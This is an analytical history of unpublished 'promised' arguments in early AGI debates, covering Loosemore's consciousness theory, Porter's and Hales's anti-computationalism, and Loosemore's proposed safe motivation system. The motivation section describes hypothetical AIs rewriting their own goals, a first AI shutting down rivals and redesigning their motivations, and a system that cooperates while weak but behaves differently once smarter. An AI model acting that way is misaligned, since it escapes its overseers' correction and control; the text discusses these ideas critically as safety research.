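# Promised but Unpublished Arguments in Early AGI Debates: What Became of Them and How Readers Weighed Them

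## What is a promissory argument, and where were the early AGI debates held?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Before 2012, much of the debate about it took place on mailing lists and blogs, where a fairly small group of regulars, some of them academics but many not, argued about whether such a machine would be conscious, what it would want, and how quickly it might surpass its makers. They often stated a conclusion and promised to give the reasons later. Sometimes the reasons followed, but in other cases they came years late, turned into a different argument, or never appeared.

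A small example comes from a sceptic on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010). Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky did not think the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that raised money to make AGI safe, was "a strong opportunity for a donor to accomplish good". He had sketched his reasons in a comment elsewhere and said he would "eventually lay out" his thoughts "more thoroughly". A reader named Nick Beckstead, who had only the outline to go on, replied that he would be glad to hear more.

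A promissory argument is a claim that someone asserts confidently, saying that a supporting argument exists or is coming, but without giving readers access to it. Karnofsky's is a mild case because the outline was already public. In a clearer case, *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (2005), Richard Loosemore claimed to have reasons, as a cognitive scientist, for a key premise but left the argument for another time.

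Promissory arguments differ from other unsupported claims, such as conjectures, sketches and secrets. Someone who offers a conjecture doesn't claim to have an argument, so readers know to doubt it. A sketch gives the argument in outline, so critics can see any holes and start on them right away. A secret is an argument that its owner withholds on purpose, and if the owner says so from the start, nobody waits for it. The writer of a promissory argument gets some of the credit due to a finished argument but gives readers less to check than a sketch would. Real messages mix these types. Karnofsky gave a sketch and a promise together, and a writer can promise an argument and later decide to keep it private.

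### The lists, the blogs and the conferences

The Extropy Institute launched the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s to discuss extropianism, roughly the hope that technology will let people overcome ageing, death and other biological limits. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a tool for browsing the archive, names notable members including Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, Julian Assange, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil. It also names Robin Hanson, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are important to this history.

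SL4 split off from the Extropians list. According to a participant's account, *my recollection of how this all got started*, Yudkowsky had been telling the Extropians that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" above what they already know, and he started a new list for the most shocking material, Shock Level Four. AGI was the big subject there. The first email went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, and SIAI was founded that July (it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI, in 2013). SL4 was for people who already thought the subject important, and its moderators meant to keep it that way. In a notice about the list's first live chat, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), Yudkowsky called it a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, and said it preferred advanced topics to repeating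 the basics. Ben Goertzel ran another list, called AGI, for people who wanted to build AGI.

The blogs brought in a wider public. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and an early snapshot of its contributor list includes Yudkowsky, philosophers such as Bostrom and Michael Huemer, and economists such as Justin Wolfers. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog whether there would be a hard takeoff, or "foom", meaning a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI through self-improvement. MIRI later made the exchange into an ebook. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, seeding it with his Overcoming Bias posts. The site had threaded comments and voting. Surprisingly, given its founder, it initially banned SIAI and Friendly AI as topics.

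Discussion moved to the blogs. Dai started threads on SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and on LessWrong from 2009. In December 2009, Thomas McCabe sent SL4 a copy of a LessWrong notice, Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009).

The AGI conferences, which began in 2008, were the nearest thing to an academic venue. From then on, it was no longer quite true that there was nowhere to submit an argument. In the announcement of the *2nd Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel asked for papers by 12 November for a meeting on 6–9 March 2009 in Arlington, Virginia, and capped registration at 150. The session chairs came from places as different as the University of Michigan, Google Research and a company called Electric Sheep. The program included a session on the future of AGI as well as technical sessions.

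### The people and their terms

Yudkowsky, a research fellow at SIAI and its best-known writer, coined the term Friendly AI for an AI designed so that its goals stay good for humanity as it improves itself. Two of his later ideas come up often. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from 2004, is the proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of the computation it carries out.

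Goertzel built AI systems. He worked at the company Novamente, taught the OpenCog framework for integrating different AI methods, and chaired the 2009 conference. Loosemore thought that safety depended on the motivation system, the part of a proposed AI design that sets the AI's goals, as distinct from its reasoning. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted machines that would learn to value human happiness and argued with SIAI about whether that would be safe. Hanson, an economist, doubted that there would be a hard takeoff.

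Dai came from cryptography. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists the Crypto++ software library and b-money, a 1998 proposal for digital cash that the bitcoin white paper cites. In the AGI debates, Dai often asked for the missing details, and supplied the most useful test of whether somebody has really published an idea. Under this test, which this report calls Dai's standard, the description must be detailed enough that a reader could find a flaw in the idea if it had one. This is demanding because a text can give readers a good intuitive grasp of a theory, and even research ideas of their own, without giving them anything definite enough to refute.

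The term "hard problem of consciousness" comes from outside the lists. The philosopher David Chalmers gave this name to the question of why physical processing is accompanied by subjective experience. Anyone who announced that a machine would or would not be conscious owed readers some view on this question.

### Why deferring was easy

A mailing list message is short and usually replies to someone, so a long argument does not fit. Writers naturally defend the step under attack and only mention the others, and no referee checks the message for missing steps before it reaches readers. A journal author who writes "I will argue for this elsewhere" at least needs an editor to accept the sentence.

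The same disputes also kept recurring. Loosemore's 2005 message replied to several people at once who had raised similar points, and in 2001 Yudkowsky was already protesting that a critic had brought the discussion back to Flare, a planned programming language whose write-up was still on the "To Do" list. Each time a dispute recurred, participants had another opportunity to say that the full account was forthcoming.

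SL4's preference for advanced topics probably made this worse, because a newcomer who asked for the foundations of somebody's view was asking for what the list preferred not to repeat. That preference is sensible when the foundations are written down and the regulars can point to them. Otherwise, the newcomer has to take them on trust or leave.

A writer could promise an argument without acting in bad faith or having a theory to protect. Anne Marie Tobias (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, tried to calm the quarrel over Flare after about a week on the Extropians list, and ended by promising that there was "a lot more to say".

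### Older complaints of the same sort

In the 1959 paper *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy proposed a program that would draw immediate conclusions from a list of premises in a formal language. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel replied that it belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", a periodical that the statistician I. J. Good had recently proposed. He also objected to an assumption in the paper's worked example, that the relation "at" is transitive (if A is at B, and B is at C, then A is at C). His comments appear in *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012). By Dai's standard, McCarthy's example was published. It was a flawed sketch, but it was much more useful to readers than a promised argument because it was definite enough for a critic to identify a specific step and call it false.

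Drew McDermott made the complaint closest to the present subject. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) placed the whole field "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". One target was the wishful mnemonic, a name that credits a program with a mental ability nobody has shown it to have. Melanie Mitchell, quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), has since made the same point about words like "understand". McDermott is also remembered for impatience with papers that described an ambitious program when the researcher had built only a preliminary version. That complaint also fits the arguments promised on the mailing lists well. But McDermott closed by professing faith that other fields, on inspection, would turn out to have equally bad faults. The same caution applies here, because without a count of promised arguments in, say,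 economics or philosophy, nobody can say that AGI writers deferred more than most.

### Sorting the outcomes

Tracing one of these promises means finding the message that made it, pinning down what its writer undertook to show, and then looking for a later text that shows it. The replies matter as well, because a promise that nobody believed cannot have misled many people. Each promise then goes into one of five classes:

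- Written up: the author put out a text that gives the promised argument in enough detail to meet Dai's standard.
- Written up in part: the author published some of the argument, but a step that the conclusion needs is missing or too vague to test.
- Replaced by something else: the author published a different argument, or a different design or theory, where the promised one should have been.
- Abandoned: no text appeared, and the author either dropped the project openly or let it lapse.
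- Withheld on purpose: the author claimed to have the argument and decided against publishing it.

Karnofsky's promise belongs in the first category. His fuller criticism, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, appeared on LessWrong in May 2012, nearly two years after the blog post.

Some cases are hard to classify, usually because the original promise was vague. If someone promised to "explain consciousness" and later published a paper on why people find consciousness puzzling, the paper could be the promised argument or a replacement, depending on how one reads the promise. The text also has to come from the person who promised it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, from August 2009, Dai saw "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish TDT any time soon and so set about constructing an alternative. Dai's work was good for decision theory, but it did not fulfill Yudkowsky's promise.

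The classes don't show whether a claim was true, because a writer can abandon a correct argument or publish a bad one in full. Calibration does take truth into account. It is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true, so a well-calibrated writer is right about nine times in ten when saying "ninety per cent". The same test applies here to sceptics of AGI, its builders and those who warned of its dangers.

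Proving that someone never published an argument is hard. It may have gone out in a conference talk, a private email, or a web page that no longer exists, and the public archives have gaps. A commenter on *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* noted that the later Extropians archive starts about a year and a half after the older one ends, so a promise from early 2002 could have been kept in messages that neither archive holds. Indexes are also incomplete. The timeline of Dai's writings mostly covers messages that opened a thread, and its compiler concedes that this probably misses substantive posts in other threads. People would be likely to defer an argument in a reply, and they might later have supplied it in one. So unless the author has said as much, "abandoned" can only mean that a search found nothing and that enough years have passed for something to have surfaced.

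The surviving cases are also the best documented ones rather than a random sample. They involve people who wrote a lot, on lists whose archives somebody preserved, with critics who kept asking. A promise kept within the week left hardly a trace, because nobody had time to complain, and a promise everybody forgot left none. Yudkowsky, who founded two of the main venues, SL4 and LessWrong, and wrote in at least two others, will inevitably appear more often than an engineer on the AGI list who announced a design in 2004 and was never heard from again. It would be a mistake to estimate from these cases what share of promises AGI writers kept, and a worse one to conclude that people who warned about AGI kept fewer than people who were trying to build it.

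## What became of the promised explanations of machine consciousness?

In his 2005 message, Loosemore put off one argument about AGI, but he later published a full argument about whether an AGI would be conscious. It appeared as *Consciousness in Human and Machine*, a six-page paper in the proceedings of the second AGI conference, published in June 2009. The paper concludes that future thinking machines will "inevitably" have the same subjective consciousness that people have. Because many people believed that self-aware machines would rebel, Loosemore thought the question was urgent and wrote that AGI researchers could not debate it at leisure as philosophers could.

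The paper meets Dai's standard, and it has weak steps. Two other writers, Mitchell Porter and Colin Hales, argued that computation cannot account for the mind and left more of their case for later.

### Why a machine would call red ineffable

Loosemore starts from a stalemate. A sceptic asks for an objective definition of consciousness and won't try to explain it without one. The other side replies that nobody can supply a definition, and that this is the problem. Loosemore decided to explain the stalemate by asking why a mind would be sure that something exists and yet have nothing to say about it.

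His answer uses a simple model of thinking that he calls the molecular framework. In it, a mind keeps one permanent entry in long-term memory for each concept, such as [chair], [sitting] or [on]. When the mind thinks about chairs, it makes working copies of the [chair] entry, called atoms, in a workspace called the foreground. Atoms link into clusters that represent whatever the mind is perceiving or thinking about. Sensory signals arrive at the edge of the foreground, where the atoms stand for simple features like colours. More abstract atoms are nearer the centre, along with a large cluster that represents the mind itself.

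Any general intelligence must also be able to examine its own concepts, and Loosemore calls the processes that do this the analysis mechanism. When someone asks what a chair is, the mechanism unpacks the [chair] atom into more basic ones, such as [legs] and [sitting]. It identifies what a concept is made of, unlike free association, which might lead from [red] to [blood] or [lips].

Suppose someone asks what red is like. The [red] atom is at the edge of the foreground and is activated directly by an incoming signal, so there are no simpler atoms beneath it. The eye and early visual system do the work of producing that signal, but they are outside the foreground, where the mechanism cannot reach. Loosemore thinks the mechanism must still return something, because if it returned nothing for every colour, all colours would be the same. He compares it to a calculator, which cannot answer "3 minus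 3" with a blank display. So the mechanism returns an atom for the subjective essence of red, which is in effect [red] again. That atom has nothing inside it either, and analysing it just produces another copy.

Being unable to describe red is odder than not knowing a word. A person can at least discuss an unfamiliar word's letters or say which dictionary to try, but the mind has a vivid, usable concept of red with no content to report. Loosemore thinks the mind can only say that there is definitely something it is like to see red and that this something is beyond description, which is what people do say. He treats the sense of self the same way, because the core of the self-model represents only itself and so contains nothing to analyze.

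This is the best part of the paper, because it derives a very strange fact about how people talk from a fairly ordinary assumption about how minds are organised. But the question was not new. On a web page of his *very old papers*, Chalmers lists one from his student days about whether machines would be puzzled about consciousness. He also admits there that another early paper was the first part of a "supposedly 3-part paper" whose remaining parts turned into something else.

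The weak step is the claim that every AGI must get stuck in the same way, whatever its design. A robot that could read the numbers its camera assigns to each pixel could unpack its [red] into three numbers and tell a colour-blind friend exactly how red differs from blue. Loosemore dealt with this kind of case in *Human and Machine Consciousness as a Boundary Effect* (2012), an expanded version of the paper. He thought that designing around the problem would probably just move the boundary, so presumably the robot would get stuck on the numbers instead. That may be right, but getting stuck doesn't seem to be enough to explain consciousness. People also run out of things to say about "and" or "exists", and they don't usually report a vivid, indescribable quality when they think about those.

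The 2012 version states the claim about all AGIs openly as a postulate, and Loosemore softens "all" to "all (or most)" when he explains it. He also changed "thinking machines of the future" in the 2009 abstract to "some future thinking machines" in the later one, but kept the word "inevitably".

### From ineffable to real

Loosemore knew the main objection would be that he had explained why people say they have indescribable experiences, while the hard problem is about the experiences themselves.

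He replied that anyone who makes this objection is using the analysis mechanism. To notice that something is missing, critics have to examine their own experience of red, compare his account of it with an ordinary account of a chair, and find his account worse, as the theory predicts they will. In 2009 he had "no space" to go through every possible objection, so he conjectured that they would all run into the same dead end. By 2012 he claimed this outright, arguing that objections to theories of consciousness always amount to the complaint that something is still missing.

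Loosemore's reply achieves less than he wanted, because people will feel that his theory leaves something out whether or not it does. So the feeling is not evidence either way. He can fairly tell critics not to rely on it, but he can't count it as support. Some objections also don't depend on introspection, such as doubts about whether a robot's concept [red] must reach a point where it can't be analyzed further.

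He partly concedes the point, granting that the argument tells us nothing about the nature of experience. He then asks whether explaining why we cannot explain something is the same as explaining it, and devotes the second half of the paper to his answer.

One option was to dismiss consciousness as an artefact of the analysis mechanism, but Loosemore thought it bizarre to dismiss something that dominates our waking lives. To decide what is real, he needed a theory of meaning, and every such theory rests on basic terms that someone can question. A philosopher who explains meaning using "possible worlds", for example, can be asked what "possible world" means. Loosemore concluded that there is no objective standard for meaning and that symbols mean whatever actual minds use them to mean. He calls this position extreme cognitive semantics.

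Loosemore looks at how people use the word "real" and finds two criteria. The first is how a concept connects to their other concepts, and unicorns fail it because they connect only to stories. The second is immediacy, so things people can see, touch or smell close at hand seem the most real. Consciousness does badly on the first, since there is almost nothing to say about it, but it is as immediate as anything can be. Loosemore gives immediacy more weight. In 2012 he added that concepts seem more real the closer they are to raw experience, so it would make little sense to call raw experience itself unreal. He concludes that experiences are real, and that scientists can say when they occur but never what they are.

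A reader could accept all of this about people and still learn nothing about machines. The criterion is the immediacy of experience, which people can apply to their own red because they already have the experience. To apply it to a machine, they would first need to know that the machine's [red] comes with an experience, which is the point in dispute. Without that knowledge, the argument shows only that a machine would call red ineffable. Loosemore admits in his conclusion that nobody could prove machine consciousness in the usual way, and he claims to be sure of it only "insofar as we can say anything at all about consciousness", which is much weaker than "inevitably".

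### The predictions

The paper, subtitled *A Theory and Some Falsifiable Predictions*, contains four predictions, all about the edge of the foreground, where analysis can go no further. Loosemore uses the philosophers' word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

- Some people with brain damage have blindsight, meaning that they can respond to things they say they cannot see. Loosemore predicts that the visual pathways responsible lie outside the reach of the analysis mechanism.
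- If engineers gave someone three kinds of infrared receptor, plus new atoms for the receptors to trigger, the person would experience three new colours. If the engineers then swapped the old and new connections just outside the boundary, ordinary visible light would produce the new colours.
- If the sound of a cello triggered the atoms that red light used to trigger, the person would have a disembodied feeling of redness.
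- If engineers fed A's visual signals into B's mind through new atoms, B would report new qualia. If they used B's existing atoms, B would say that A's qualia were the same as hers.

No test of these predictions seems to have been published. Loosemore wrote in 2009 that testing them would require nanotechnology that could rewire a brain "on the fly". In 2012 he still had no results, and said the predictions were on record for some future experimenter to test.

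Testing these predictions would take more than new technology. Loosemore acknowledged in 2012 that nobody knew where the boundary was in the human brain. If researchers located it by finding the point where people stop reporting awareness, the blindsight prediction could not fail, so they would first have to identify the analysis mechanism in some other way. Tests of the other three predictions would have to rely on subjects' reports. Success would support Loosemore's account of why people talk about consciousness as they do, but someone who thinks his account leaves out the experience itself could predict the same reports.

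The 2012 version suggests building a human-level AGI with an analysis mechanism and asking it about consciousness, which wouldn't require brain surgery. But an AI might just repeat what people say about consciousness. The LessWrong post *my intellectual journey to solve the hard problem* proposes an experiment that might avoid this problem. Researchers would see whether AIs in a simulation reinvent the hard problem, then read the logs to find out what made them say it. That would be a good test of the first half of Loosemore's argument. According to the post, it would solve the hard problem altogether, but the logs would still only show why the AIs said what they did.

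### What Loosemore still owed

Loosemore finished this argument, but it came with new promises. He called the paper "the first part of a research program" on consciousness, emotion and friendliness in AGI. For the molecular framework, he cited a 2007 paper and a forthcoming one with the psychologist Trevor Harley.

The paper with Harley did appear, so it counts as written up. The bibliography of Loosemore's 2012 chapter lists it as "Brains and Minds", pages 217–240 of an MIT Press book from 2010. The book's title had changed from *Foundations of Functional Neuroimaging* to *Foundational Issues in Human Brain Mapping*, so anyone who searched for the title Loosemore gave in 2009 could easily have concluded that the paper never came out. His argument about consciousness depended little on the paper anyway, since he had said that it did not need the details of the framework.

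Subscribers to the AGI list had already seen the Harley paper. In November 2008 they spent about a week arguing over its attack on a 2005 neuroscience study, which had found brain cells that respond to pictures of particular people, such as Jennifer Aniston. Loosemore and Harley called the study's conclusion incoherent. Goertzel read the study and strongly disagreed. He thought its title was misleading, but said the researchers had explicitly denied that single neurons code uniquely for single things. Loosemore (2008) answered that quoting their words again did not remove the inconsistency, and complained that all the criticism on the list had "completely ignored the actual content" of the argument. If he was right, writing the argument out had not led critics to engage with it. Still, Goertzel could compare a claim in the paper with a passage from the study and explain why he thought the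 claim was wrong, which he could not have done if the argument had only been promised.

The programme on consciousness and emotion was written up in part, with emotion covered less fully. The 2012 chapter opens with four questions, all about consciousness. Its theory of emotion, stated in one sentence, is that emotions involve activity from deeper centres in the brain that are "(arguably)" beyond the reach of the foreground. This extends the account of red to feelings such as fear, but it doesn't establish which emotions an AGI would have, if any. Friendliness depended on Loosemore's design for a safe motivation system, which was a separate and longer project.

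### Mitchell Porter's missing theory

Porter argued on LessWrong for years that the standard computational view of the mind was wrong. *Dennett's "Consciousness Explained"*, another contributor's notes on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book, names him as the person who frequently raised the problem of qualia on the site.

In *How to think like a quantum monadologist* (2009), Porter called it "just obvious" that physics as we know it does not contain colour, "so something has to change". He recognised that people would not change their minds until they saw a concrete alternative, so he tried to describe one.

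Porter's explanation begins with qubits, the quantum counterpart of ordinary bits. Three qubits can share a state such as |011⟩ + |101⟩ + |110⟩. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, all three terms are real. Someone who believes in only one world would normally pick one term, say |011⟩, which describes three separate qubits. Porter points out that it is just as valid to write the sum as (|01⟩ + |10⟩)|1⟩ + |110⟩ and treat (|01⟩ + |10⟩)|1⟩ as the real part. The first two qubits are then entangled, meaning that neither has a state of its own, and Porter counts them as one thing. He calls such things monads, after the indivisible units in Leibniz's philosophy, though Porter's can interact. He thinks a conscious self is a very large monad in the brain, whose structure is described by the mathematics and whose real nature is at least partly revealed in experience.

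A reader asked Porter which step of his reasoning required quantum mechanics. Porter replied that an experience has parts but not spatial parts, so it cannot be identical to anything assembled from pieces in space, and that entanglement is the only example in physics of complexity that isn't spatial. This is at least an argument that people can dispute, and one objection is that a computer program also has parts that aren't spatial. Porter would say that a program is only an abstraction, but then he needs to show that an experience is not a physical process described abstractly.

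Most of the theory was still missing. Porter called it "more of a research program than a theory" and counted about a dozen pieces of handwaving that he would have to turn into definite propositions. He thought quantum effects mattered to cognition but could not yet say where or how. Many of the replies were hostile. Several readers called the post woo, and one thought Porter's conviction was far more likely to come from an imperfect brain than from a gap in physics. They had reason to be unimpressed, but Porter had been candid that the theory did not exist yet. That made the positive half of his view a conjecture, though he was much more confident about the negative half.

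Porter argued in *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology* (August 2012) that the question mattered for SIAI's work. He considered an AI that learns by finding the simplest state machine that could have produced its data. A state machine is a system defined entirely by its possible states and the rules for moving between them. Such an AI could work out that X was probably caused by Y, and Y by Z, but according to Porter it could never work out that Y is a pain. A programmer would have to tell it, and the programmer might have a false theory of the mind.

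Porter still had only a glimpse of the true theory: a mass of entangled electrons "somewhere in the brain", perhaps described by iterated Clifford algebras. He wrote that he needed to discuss the monads with neuroscientists, biophysicists and quantum physicists, and that he was not trying to promote them here. For the philosophy, he pointed to transcendental phenomenology, Edmund Husserl's method of studying experience from the inside, which he thought a strong candidate for the final answer. He admitted in the comments that he mentioned it more often than he explained it, because it was so hard, and that he had not verified its claims for himself.

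Readers noticed the missing argument. One asked where Porter had explained why qualia could not fit into a state machine. Another thought the thesis "probably true but unproven". A third said Porter's certainty about his conclusions was hard to justify. Yudkowsky responded instead to Porter's suspicion, in the same post, that SIAI wanted to hand hard philosophical problems to an AI or to simulated researchers. He said he had repeatedly been sceptical of such plans, because someone with no idea how to solve a philosophical problem cannot know that a given computation will solve it.

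Porter wrote up part of his case against computation. He explained why a purely computational description leaves out what a state feels like, but not why a computer's states could not feel like anything. In August 2012, nearly three years after the sketch, his positive theory was still unwritten, but he had not abandoned it.

### Colin Hales's refutation and his test

Hales, an engineer at the University of Melbourne, disagreed more directly with people building AGI. In August 2009, he announced in the mailing list thread *Can mind be a computation if physics is fundamental?* (2009) that he had written a detailed, 30-page refutation of computationalism, the view that the mind is a computation, and that it was in peer review. In a later message, which Quentin Anciaux (2009) quoted in a reply, he said he wanted to stop the AGI community's "delusion" that this sort of computing would ever create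 a mind. He thought the community was wasting millions of dollars on the idea.

A paper in peer review is a better promise than most because a complete text exists and reviewers are checking it. But until it is published, everyone else has to take the author's word that the refutation works.

Hales did publish on a related question. He announced *A scientifically sound, objective test for consciousness* to the same list, and his journal article describes a test designed specifically for AGI. He holds that human scientists rely on subjective experience to connect them with the outside world, which lets them recognise and adapt to things they have never met before. He concludes that if an AGI can behave as a scientist does, it must have subjective experience too.

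The test is specific enough to criticise. It assumes that nothing can do science without experience. A machine that did science and felt nothing would pass, and nobody could tell from the result that it was a mistake. The test also can't replace the promised refutation, because if an ordinary computer passed, Hales would have to accept that computing had created a mind after all.

### Machine consciousness in 2025 and 2026

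Recent work is much less certain. In *AI and Consciousness* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that experts do not know whether AI systems will soon be conscious, and will not know before people have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed. He lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness. One is "wonderfulness", the way consciousness seems, perhaps mistakenly, impossible to reduce to anything physical or functional, which is close to what Loosemore was trying to explain. Schwitzgebel does not think that introspection, conceptual analysis or near-term science can settle which of the ten are essential, so even a machine built to Loosemore's specification would leave the question open. The March 2026 version, subtitled *A Skeptical Overview*, keeps to this view. *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, a blog post, describes a team that considers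 only computational theories, on the grounds that the alternatives are either trivial or impossible to research. That rules out Porter's approach. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers that Schwitzgebel cites, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 60% by 2100. With opinion this divided, Loosemore's "inevitably" and Hales's "delusion" both look far too confident for the arguments they had, whichever of them turns out to be right.

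## Was the promised safe motivation system ever fully described?

Loosemore also argued that an AGI with a human-like motivation system, but without human aggression and selfishness, would be reliably safe. If he was right, SIAI was worrying about the wrong kind of machine. He defended versions of this claim on SL4 in 2005, on the Extropians' later mailing list in 2011 and in a conference paper in 2014. His conclusion stayed much the same, but his argument kept changing, and he never developed the design beyond a sketch.

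### A curious machine chooses compassion

In August 2005, Loosemore asked readers of the SL4 mailing list to imagine an AI whose motivation system contains only curiosity, with no morality or compassion. He said it needed curiosity because otherwise it "just lies in the crib and dribbles".

The AI reads about motivation systems, looks at its own blueprint and sees that its pleasure in learning comes from a module. It starts to wonder what other pleasures would be like. Since it can build and install new modules in itself, it could come to enjoy anything, including making paperclips. So it has to decide what it would like to enjoy.

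Loosemore compared the options to infinite series of numbers, which either converge or diverge. He considered a passion for paperclips or murder divergent because it could take over the AI so completely that it eventually wipes out all sentient beings. He counted indifference as divergent too, since an AI that puts no limits on its later choices might do the same by accident. He considered compassion for sentient beings convergent because it limits every later experiment. Loosemore believed the AI would side with sentient beings because it would know that they are rare and fragile, and that its own thoughts and feelings are the products of earlier ones.

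He was surprisingly cautious about this last step. He wrote that the AI would have "no criteria either way" and would be "slightly inclined to favor the convergent choice". A slight inclination is little assurance for a decision he also called the hinge point in the history of the solar system. Elsewhere in the message he was much more confident. He dismissed the possibility that somebody else's nastier AI could overpower the compassionate one as "Not going to happen", because the first AI would shut down its rivals and redesign their motivations.

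Brian Atkins, another subscriber, had objected that an AI can understand its goal perfectly and still have no reason to change it. He asked where in its program an AI that wants only paperclips would decide to want something else. Loosemore replied that he sometimes lost patience with his son and shouted, and afterwards wished he could switch off the "anger module" responsible. He thought this wish came from "pure self-knowledge" and not from some further motivation. That seems wrong, because a father who regrets shouting at his son already loves him. Without that love, he would understand his anger just as well but probably wouldn't mind it.

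The whole argument also assumes that an AI's intellect and motivation must be separate parts. Loosemore claimed to have reasons for this premise "as a cognitive scientist", but left them for another time. A cognitive scientist's opinion about how minds divide up deserves some weight, though his training was in human minds and the claim was about machines that nobody had designed yet. He wanted the list to concentrate on the AI's moment of choice and described the rest of the argument as "just easy stuff", presumably including the premise he had not defended.

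### Wilson's reply to the experimental plan

By October, Loosemore had a plan for studying motivation systems by experiment. Michael Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, quoted much of it to criticize it.

SIAI's supporters hoped to prove that an AI would be safe before anyone switched it on. Loosemore thought this was hopeless and compared it to proving that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. In a complex system, simple local rules can produce overall behaviour that nobody can predict from the rules, so researchers would have to build such systems and watch them. He wanted software that would let a non-hacker produce 100 designs for a mind, run them on the same data and compare the results within a week. Researchers could then give small cognitive systems different motivation systems and let them meet in simple virtual worlds to see which ones cooperated,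 how they reacted to threats and whether any showed signs of breaking down.

Loosemore wrote that "we might well discover" that motivation is separate from intellect in these systems, as it appears to be in people. In August he had taken this as given. It makes more sense as a hypothesis, but that means his August argument relied on a result he was still hoping to get.

Wilson did not think the approach was new, since researchers had been trying out systems of interacting local mechanisms for at least two decades, and he named several. Loosemore answered that nobody had systematically varied the local mechanisms of a complete AGI. In a second message the same day, Wilson pointed to Eurisko, a self-modifying program for which Douglas Lenat had tried hundreds of hand-made heuristics. No complete AGI existed, so Loosemore's standard ruled out Eurisko and every other possible precedent. Wilson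 also doubted the figure of 100 designs a week, because people cannot invent complicated designs that fast. The designs would have to be either very simple or very similar.

His objection about safety was more serious. He conceded that the experiments on motivation did "not appear unreasonable" and resembled something Goertzel had long favoured. But he called them "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic", and thought that designing a stable, friendly motivation system by trial and error "will probably get everyone killed". A small program in a toy world is unlikely to kill anyone, but researchers could draw the wrong conclusion from it, because a system that cooperates while it is weak and simple might behave quite differently once it is smarter than they are. Wilson mentioned this problem only in passing. He also said it was an open question how cleanly the human brain separates motivation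 from its other functions.

Wilson also left ideas undisclosed. He believed that AI needed a research methodology, but said that "what I have in mind is not what you're on about" and didn't describe it. He claimed that first-principles research on Friendly AI had already produced strong evidence against starting from a human-like mind. When Loosemore called this research "armchair speculation", Wilson admitted that he had no theory of Friendly AI and was not working on one. He said he could see SIAI making steady progress on the precursors to a theory, but named none of them. Loosemore had at least described his method well enough for Wilson to object to it, but Wilson disclosed too little of his own for anyone to assess it.

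### Many weak constraints

More than five years later, Kelly Anderson spent about two hours reading Loosemore's papers and website. The website stated that "our research" showed the usual ways of controlling an AI to be "inherently unstable", whereas engineers could make a human-like equivalent "extremely stable". Anderson asked on the Extropians' list whether Loosemore meant that humans were safe.

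In *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, Loosemore (2011) replied that he wanted to copy the mechanism of human motivation, which he called weak constraint relaxation.

A familiar example from the psychology of reading shows the basic idea. When a sloppy letter could be an A or an H, people read it as an A between C and T ("CAT") and as an H between T and E ("THE"). Each part of the word slightly influences how people read the other parts, and they settle on the reading that fits best overall, without any single rule deciding it.

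Loosemore thought that all thinking works this way. The atoms of his consciousness paper, which he now called agents, keep adjusting to suit their neighbours. Signals from the senses hold some agents in place, and clusters grow around these. The motivation system also holds agents in place. It is a diffuse collection of agents that push the thinking part to want certain things and pursue them in certain ways. A bizarre new desire would clash with a great many of these agents at once, so the system would always settle back close to where it started.

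People also have selfish and aggressive modules, which evolution gave them for fighting their way to the top. Leave those out, Loosemore argued, and the result is "an altruistic saint of an AGI". He claimed three safety properties for it:

- If it starts out wanting to help humanity because it feels that it belongs with us, it can only develop new ideas about how to behave that fit that motivation.
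- If it gets the chance to redesign itself, it will want to keep the original motivation, so its values will not drift.
- Random damage, such as a cosmic ray hitting the motivation module, is very unlikely to make it violent. Loosemore compared this to a cosmic ray giving a person a fully working third arm.

The full story was "too much for a post here", and he cited no paper or experiment for the research mentioned on his website.

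Using many constraints can make a motivation system more reliable. Suppose 1,000 separate constraints hold a motivation in place, each has a one in ten chance of being faulty, and the faults are independent. The chance that more than half are faulty is less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰, whereas a machine whose goal is a single, equally unreliable line of code has a one in ten chance of disaster. But the calculation assumes independence. If the designers have misunderstood empathy and all 1,000 constraints reflect that misunderstanding, they will all be wrong together, and the system will settle very stably on the wrong motivation. SIAI was worried about mistakes by the designers, and redundancy protects against cosmic rays much better than it protects against those.

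The third-arm comparison is also misleading, because damage can remove something without adding anything. An injury to the front of the brain makes some people callous, presumably without building a new module for callousness. A powerful AGI could likewise become very dangerous just by losing its empathy.

The new argument is also hard to reconcile with the old one. In 2005, Loosemore argued that an AI could start with nothing but curiosity, or even with violent motivations, and would probably reason its way to compassion. He wrote that its final motivations were "quite probably not determined by the motivations it starts with". In 2011, he argued that the AI would be safe because its starting motivations would persist through every redesign. He could say that compassion is the one motivation that lasts once an AI has it, and his 2005 remarks about convergent choices suggest this. But if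 understanding can override a built-in module for anger, he needed to explain why it could never override one for empathy.

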